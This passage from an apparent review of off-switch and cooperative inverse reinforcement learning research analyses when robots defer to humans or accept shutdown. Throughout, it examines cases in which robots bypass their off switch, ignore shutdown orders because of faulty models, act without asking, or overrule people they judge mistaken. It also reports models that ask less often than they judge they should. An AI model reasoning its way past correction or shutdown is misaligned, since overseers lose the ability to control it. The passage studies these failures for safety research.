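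Proposition 4.1 already implies that the first robot would never defer. The more useful finding is that an approximation of uncertainty that takes little computation led to much the same decisions as one that takes much more. However, the humans were simulated, and the robot knew the distribution from which their utility functions were drawn. Knowing the distribution matters because comparisons without noise show only how a person ranks the options. The robot's estimate of how much she prefers one option to another then depends on its prior assumptions, and its decision to defer depends on that estimate. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that the human and the robot are unlikely to share a known prior in real applications, and they leave the effect of the prior to future work.

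In the later paper, Benavoli and colleagues also consider people for whom neither option is better. Suppose Alice cares about comfort and money but has no settled way of trading one against the other. She may accept a comfortable but expensive room one day and refuse it the next. They point out that a robot that forces her to choose will take her for someone who makes errors. The 2017 model cannot represent her properly, because it gives every action a single value, which implies that there is always a right answer. Without a right answer, an accuracy of 75% has no meaning. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people report that they cannot compare two options.

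### How much game theory the model contains

Wängberg and colleagues criticised the original analysis as not fully game-theoretic because its human was not rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who wrote that analysis, had said they modelled the human game-theoretically. Who is right depends on what counts as a player. Wright and Leyton-Brown report that researchers generally call an agent strategic if it maximises its own utility given explicit beliefs about what others will do, and nonstrategic if it follows a fixed, known rule. Their own definition includes a weaker requirement, that a strategic agent's behaviour must sometimes change when only the other agents' payoffs change.

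The human in the 2017 model fails even this requirement. Her answer depends only on the action's value and her own type, so changing the robot's payoffs would not change it. Wright and Leyton-Brown define the requirement for games in which everyone moves at once, so it applies here only by analogy. The robot does take her payoffs into account within each subgame, but it never knows which subgame it is in. The only information about her that it uses to choose a move is two fixed probabilities, p_r+ and p_r−, so it faces an ordinary decision under uncertainty. Both probabilities come from outside the model, as β does in the soft-max version.

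This is partly due to the order of play, since a fully informed player who moves last never needs to reason about anyone else. Giving the human goals does make the model a game in the formal sense, with two players who each choose a best response. But her goals would matter only if she had to move earlier, or if the robot had information she lacked and she needed to work out why it was asking.

The critics' game could have given the human a strategic decision, because she moves first and her message affects what the robot does. In their main analysis, however, each type of human can send only one message, so Nature in effect chooses it for her. They relax this later and argue that she has no reason to lie, since the robot wants what she wants. (They set aside a possible exception, in which she knows in advance how noise will affect her choice.)

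The 2017 representation matches human error only because the human has a single move, at the end of the game. If she could also choose a message to send the robot, a person who sometimes makes mistakes would still try to report her preferences honestly, whereas a player who maximises −u would pick whichever message made the robot do worst by her real preferences. The robot would then have to guard against deliberate deception even though the person was only careless.

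## Whether a robot that reasons this way can be relied on to accept shutdown

A robot that follows the corrected 2017 formula will sometimes act without asking, or bypass its off switch, because it expects the human to decide badly. People disagree about whether this is a defect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot can serve a badly mistaken person by overriding her, as the car does when it ignores the toddler. They conclude that designers should make machines appropriately uncertain about what people want, because uncertainty gives a machine a reason to accept correction. Russell, one of the group, later treated the result as a step towards "provably beneficial AI".

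Neth replies that the proof covers only humans who never err. If the human might give a wrong answer, whether the robot accepts shutdown depends on its prior beliefs, which designers may find as hard to get right as its goal.

### How little error it takes

Neth returns to the hotel booking with the range of −10 to 90, where booking outright is worth 40, G is 40.5 and L is 0.5. Now let Alice answer wrongly with probability ε, whether or not she wants the room. Asking her is worth

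(1 − ε) × 40.5 − ε × 0.5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40 when ε is more than 0.5/41, so Rob stops asking if Alice is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time. The corrected formula of Wängberg and colleagues gives the same limit, requiring her to be 98.8% accurate. Neth reaches it by using Bayes' theorem to work out how likely Alice is to want the room given her answer.

Alice may err less than 1.2% of the time on a simple yes or no, but the threshold falls as Rob becomes more confident. If the range is −1 to 99, Rob asks only if Alice errs less than about once in 9,800 answers, and otherwise books without asking. For any error rate above zero, the robot stops asking once it is confident enough.

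Alice's answer could mislead Rob if he mishears it, a problem that better engineering could fix. She might also lie, deceive herself about what she wants, or say something untrue for strategic reasons. Neth points out that a robot designed to ignore these possibilities would have a poor model of human psychology and do badly at many tasks that involve people.

### Listening to an answer and being bound by it

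Rob's refusal to ask seems to conflict with the standard result that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Neth explains that a robot that defers gets information but also gives up the option of going ahead if the human says no.

Suppose Alice errs 2% of the time. Being bound by her answer is worth 39.68 to Rob. Hearing it and then choosing freely is worth 40, the same as booking without asking, because he would book even if she said no. He would think it about 84% likely that she meant the no, but an unwanted room loses only 5 on average and a wanted one gains 45, so booking against her stated wishes would still be worth about 2.8 on average. A robot can therefore value information about what people want, collect it, and still overrule them.

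This is the right decision by Rob's own figures. If the figures are reasonable, we might agree, which is the strength of the Berkeley group's position. But suppose that Rob's range of −10 to 90 is wrong, that the correct range is −40 to 60, and that Alice errs 5% of the time. Rob values asking at 38.45 and booking at 40, so it books. With the correct range, booking is worth 10 and asking is worth 16.7. Alice loses 6.7 on average because Rob acted on a wrong belief that she had no chance to correct.

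Neth says that the right prior, the belief a robot starts with, is presumably as hard to specify as the right goal. This may be too pessimistic, because the prior only has to be wide enough, not exactly right. With the range of −40 to 60, Rob asks unless Alice errs more than 30.8% of the time. Designers could make the prior wider than seems necessary and accept a less useful robot. They would still have to ensure that the robot stayed uncertain about the things that matter, in situations they had not foreseen. Neth's example of a high-stakes case, taken from Russell, is a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A robot confident enough in the plan would carry it out without asking.

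Neth also gives reasons why a robot might avoid information even if Alice never erred:

- The robot might not maximise expected value. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent that follows one may refuse evidence because it could be misleading. Agents that dislike acting on imprecise probabilities can refuse it too.
- The robot might not trust itself to revise its beliefs correctly. Exact updating by the rules of probability is computationally intractable in general, and any physical machine can malfunction. If a robot gives its own updating even a small chance of going wrong, there are situations in which it does better to refuse free information.

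Designers could avoid the decision theories in the first item, though the robot might then ignore attitudes to risk that many people hold. Its updating would still be approximate. However, both objections matter most when the robot hears the human's answer and then chooses what to do. If the human's decision takes effect automatically, the robot has no updating to do, and its main reason not to defer is that she might be wrong.

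Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another gap. In their game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn from those sources, and only then decide whether to act.

### Robots with the wrong model

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied a robot that may disobey orders. In each round the human orders one of several actions, and the robot then chooses what to do. The value of an action depends on its features, such as price and comfort, and on how much weight the human gives each one. She knows the weights, and the robot infers them from her orders.

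The main result is that the best possible robot follows every order only if the human is perfectly rational. If she makes mistakes, a robot that acts on its average estimate of her preference weights does better than one that always obeys. As it learns, it comes to follow her orders only when they are best. An error-prone human eventually gains more from such a robot than a careful human does, but the robot takes longer to learn what she wants because her orders are less informative.

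This supports the case for overriding people, but it assumes the robot's model is right. Milli and colleagues simulated robots that chose among ten actions, and varied which features the robots' models included. Robots whose models left out features the human cared about were less obedient than they should have been, and could do worse than if they had followed every order. Irrelevant extra features made robots more obedient, and these robots still did better than blindly obedient ones. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should err on the side of obedience for now.

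They also proposed a safeguard in which the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether its model fits them. If it doesn't, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped robots whose models were missing features and did not harm the others.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an error that this check would miss. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game.) Suppose the robot's software treats two different actions as the same action. The robot will seem to predict the human's orders perfectly, pass the check, and then always carry out the worse action. If the better action is shutting down, the robot will always ignore shutdown orders.

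Carey's main example is a robot that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth either 2 or −50. The two values are equally likely, and only the human knows which is correct. In 10% of cases, a programming error flips a sign, so the robot mistakes the possible −50 for +54. It then takes the risky action whatever the human says, because it believes the action is worth at least 2. Half of those cases, or 5% of the total, result in −50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% can add at most 1.9, so the human loses on average no matter what orders she gives.

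If a robot can disregard a shutdown order, uncertainty gives it a reason to accept the order only if it thinks acting might be worse than shutting down. The faulty robot is uncertain about the risky action, but it thinks both possible values are better than the 0 it would get by switching off, so its L is zero in the 2017 model. It gains nothing by deferring even to a perfect human, and it expects to lose by deferring to one who might err.

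If the robot is hard-wired to obey shutdown orders, the human can order the safe action and switch the robot off if it takes the risky path instead. That is worth 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. But a robot that can skip the stage where she would switch it off may do so, and then she loses again. Carey tried rewarding the robot for shutting down, but with a large reward it shut down even when it was working properly. With a reward exactly equal to what it would lose by shutting down, it would still bypass the switch for any small gain. Carey recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even if the rest of the program is wrong, and a robot with no reason to remove it. Such a system seems feasible to Carey, but the paper does not construct one.

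### When the robot knows something the human does not

So far the human has known what the action is worth, even if she sometimes chose wrongly. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption and find that a robot may have good reason not to ask even a perfectly rational human.

In the paper's file-deletion game, an assistant has code that would delete files on the human's computer. The human knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is a legacy type written for 1.0 or a modern type written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and leaving the code unused is worth 0.

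| Human's system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human cannot tell which code it has. On version 1.0, running unknown code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she approves. With these choices, the average payoff over both versions is 1.

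Under the best joint policy, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human still refuses on 1.0 and approves on 2.0, and the average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 7/4. Running legacy code unasked is worth 1 on average, but asking about it would lead her to block it when it would work and allow it when it would fail.

The 2017 formula gives the right answer here if we apply it separately to each type of code. When the assistant always asks, the human is always wrong about legacy code and always right about modern code. For legacy code, G is 1.5 and L is 0.5, so asking is worth −0.5 and acting is worth 1. For modern code, G and L are both 2.5, so asking is worth 2.5 and acting is worth 0.

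The human's accuracies depend on the assistant's own policy. If the assistant asked only about legacy code, she could infer the type from being asked. She would then approve on 1.0, refuse on 2.0, and be right every time about the code she had always misjudged. Wängberg and colleagues treat her accuracies as fixed facts about which the robot has beliefs. But when the robot has private information, the human has to reason strategically. Her accuracy and the robot's policy then depend on each other, so the robot cannot look up her accuracy before choosing a policy.

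Telling the human more does not always make the assistant ask more. In a variant of the game there are three equally likely versions and two types of code:

| Human's system | Value of running type A | Value of running type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of her version number, the assistant's best policy is always to ask. She approves only on 2.0, and the average value is 1. If she sees the whole number, the assistant's best policy is to run type A without asking and ask only about type B. She can then safely approve on 1.1, because she knows that any code she is asked about is type B. The average value rises to 4/3, although the assistant defers less.

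More communication can also make the assistant defer less. If it can send only a limited set of messages, adding one more message can take it from always deferring to almost never deferring. But if it can tell the human everything it has observed, there is always a best policy in which it defers every time.

These robots avoid shutdown because doing so raises the payoff they share with the human. Garber and colleagues say there is still reason to object, because that payoff may leave out part of what the human cares about. They leave open how often games like these arise in practice.

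### Several robots under one human

A robot that would defer if it were the only robot may stop deferring when there are others. Agrawal and colleagues show this with two robots that each control an advertising campaign and answer to the same marketing manager. Each can run its advert, ask the manager, or scrap the campaign. If both adverts run, the firm splits its budget, and the combined value is 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second.

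Each robot expects its own advert to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. The manager makes soft-max errors with β = 1. If the other campaign is scrapped, either robot prefers to ask, which is worth 0.49, compared with 0.48 for running the advert. When both campaigns are possible, their expected payoffs are as follows, with robot 1's first and each calculated from that robot's own beliefs:

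| | Robot 2 runs its advert | Robot 2 asks |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 runs its advert | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Robot 1 asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

Robot 1 does better by running its advert without asking the manager, whatever robot 2 does, and robot 2's best reply is to run its own without asking. So neither asks, although both would expect to do better if both asked. A robot that asks risks letting the manager run only the other robot's advert, which it expects to lose money.

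A robot that would defer on its own also defers alongside other robots if the values of their actions add up. Its decision depends on how much value its action adds to what the others do, which in this case equals the value of its action alone. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for any beliefs and any number of robots, provided that the human makes soft-max errors.

In the advertising example, once robot 2 has decided to run its advert, robot 1's advert adds 0.4 times its own value minus 0.4 times the value of robot 2's. Robot 1 expects this to be 0.384, with a variance of 0.32. It would ask only if the mean were at most σ²/(2β), which is 0.16 here, so it acts without asking. Even a fixed bonus can stop a robot from asking. With β = 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the limit is 0.5, so a single robot that expects 0.4 from its action defers. If a second robot's action brings an extra 0.15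 when combined with the first, the first robot's mean rises to 0.55 and it acts. Agrawal and colleagues report that deference also failed under many other ways of combining values, so they regard the additive case as the exception.

### What experiments have measured

The recent experiments described here measure some of the quantities in the formula, but none tests the whole rule. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject actions proposed by an AI agent. With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers judged 91.7% of the harmless actions and 45% of the unsafe ones correctly. With a second interface, which spelled out the combined effect of the agent's steps, the figures were 85.8% and 75.8%. Under the corrected formula, an agent should ask when L/G is between 0.19 and 1.67 with the ordinary prompt,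 and between 0.19 and 3.55 with the second interface. The second interface would therefore give a cautious agent more reason to ask, but would hardly change the point at which a confident agent stops asking. These accuracies do not account for the stakes, and the agent in the study could not choose whether to ask.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, found that language models differ widely in how confident they must be before they act instead of passing a decision on, and that they misjudge their own accuracy. *DelegationBench* (2026) compared models' judgements about when an agent should stop to ask with what they did as the agent. Every model tested asked less often than it judged an agent should.
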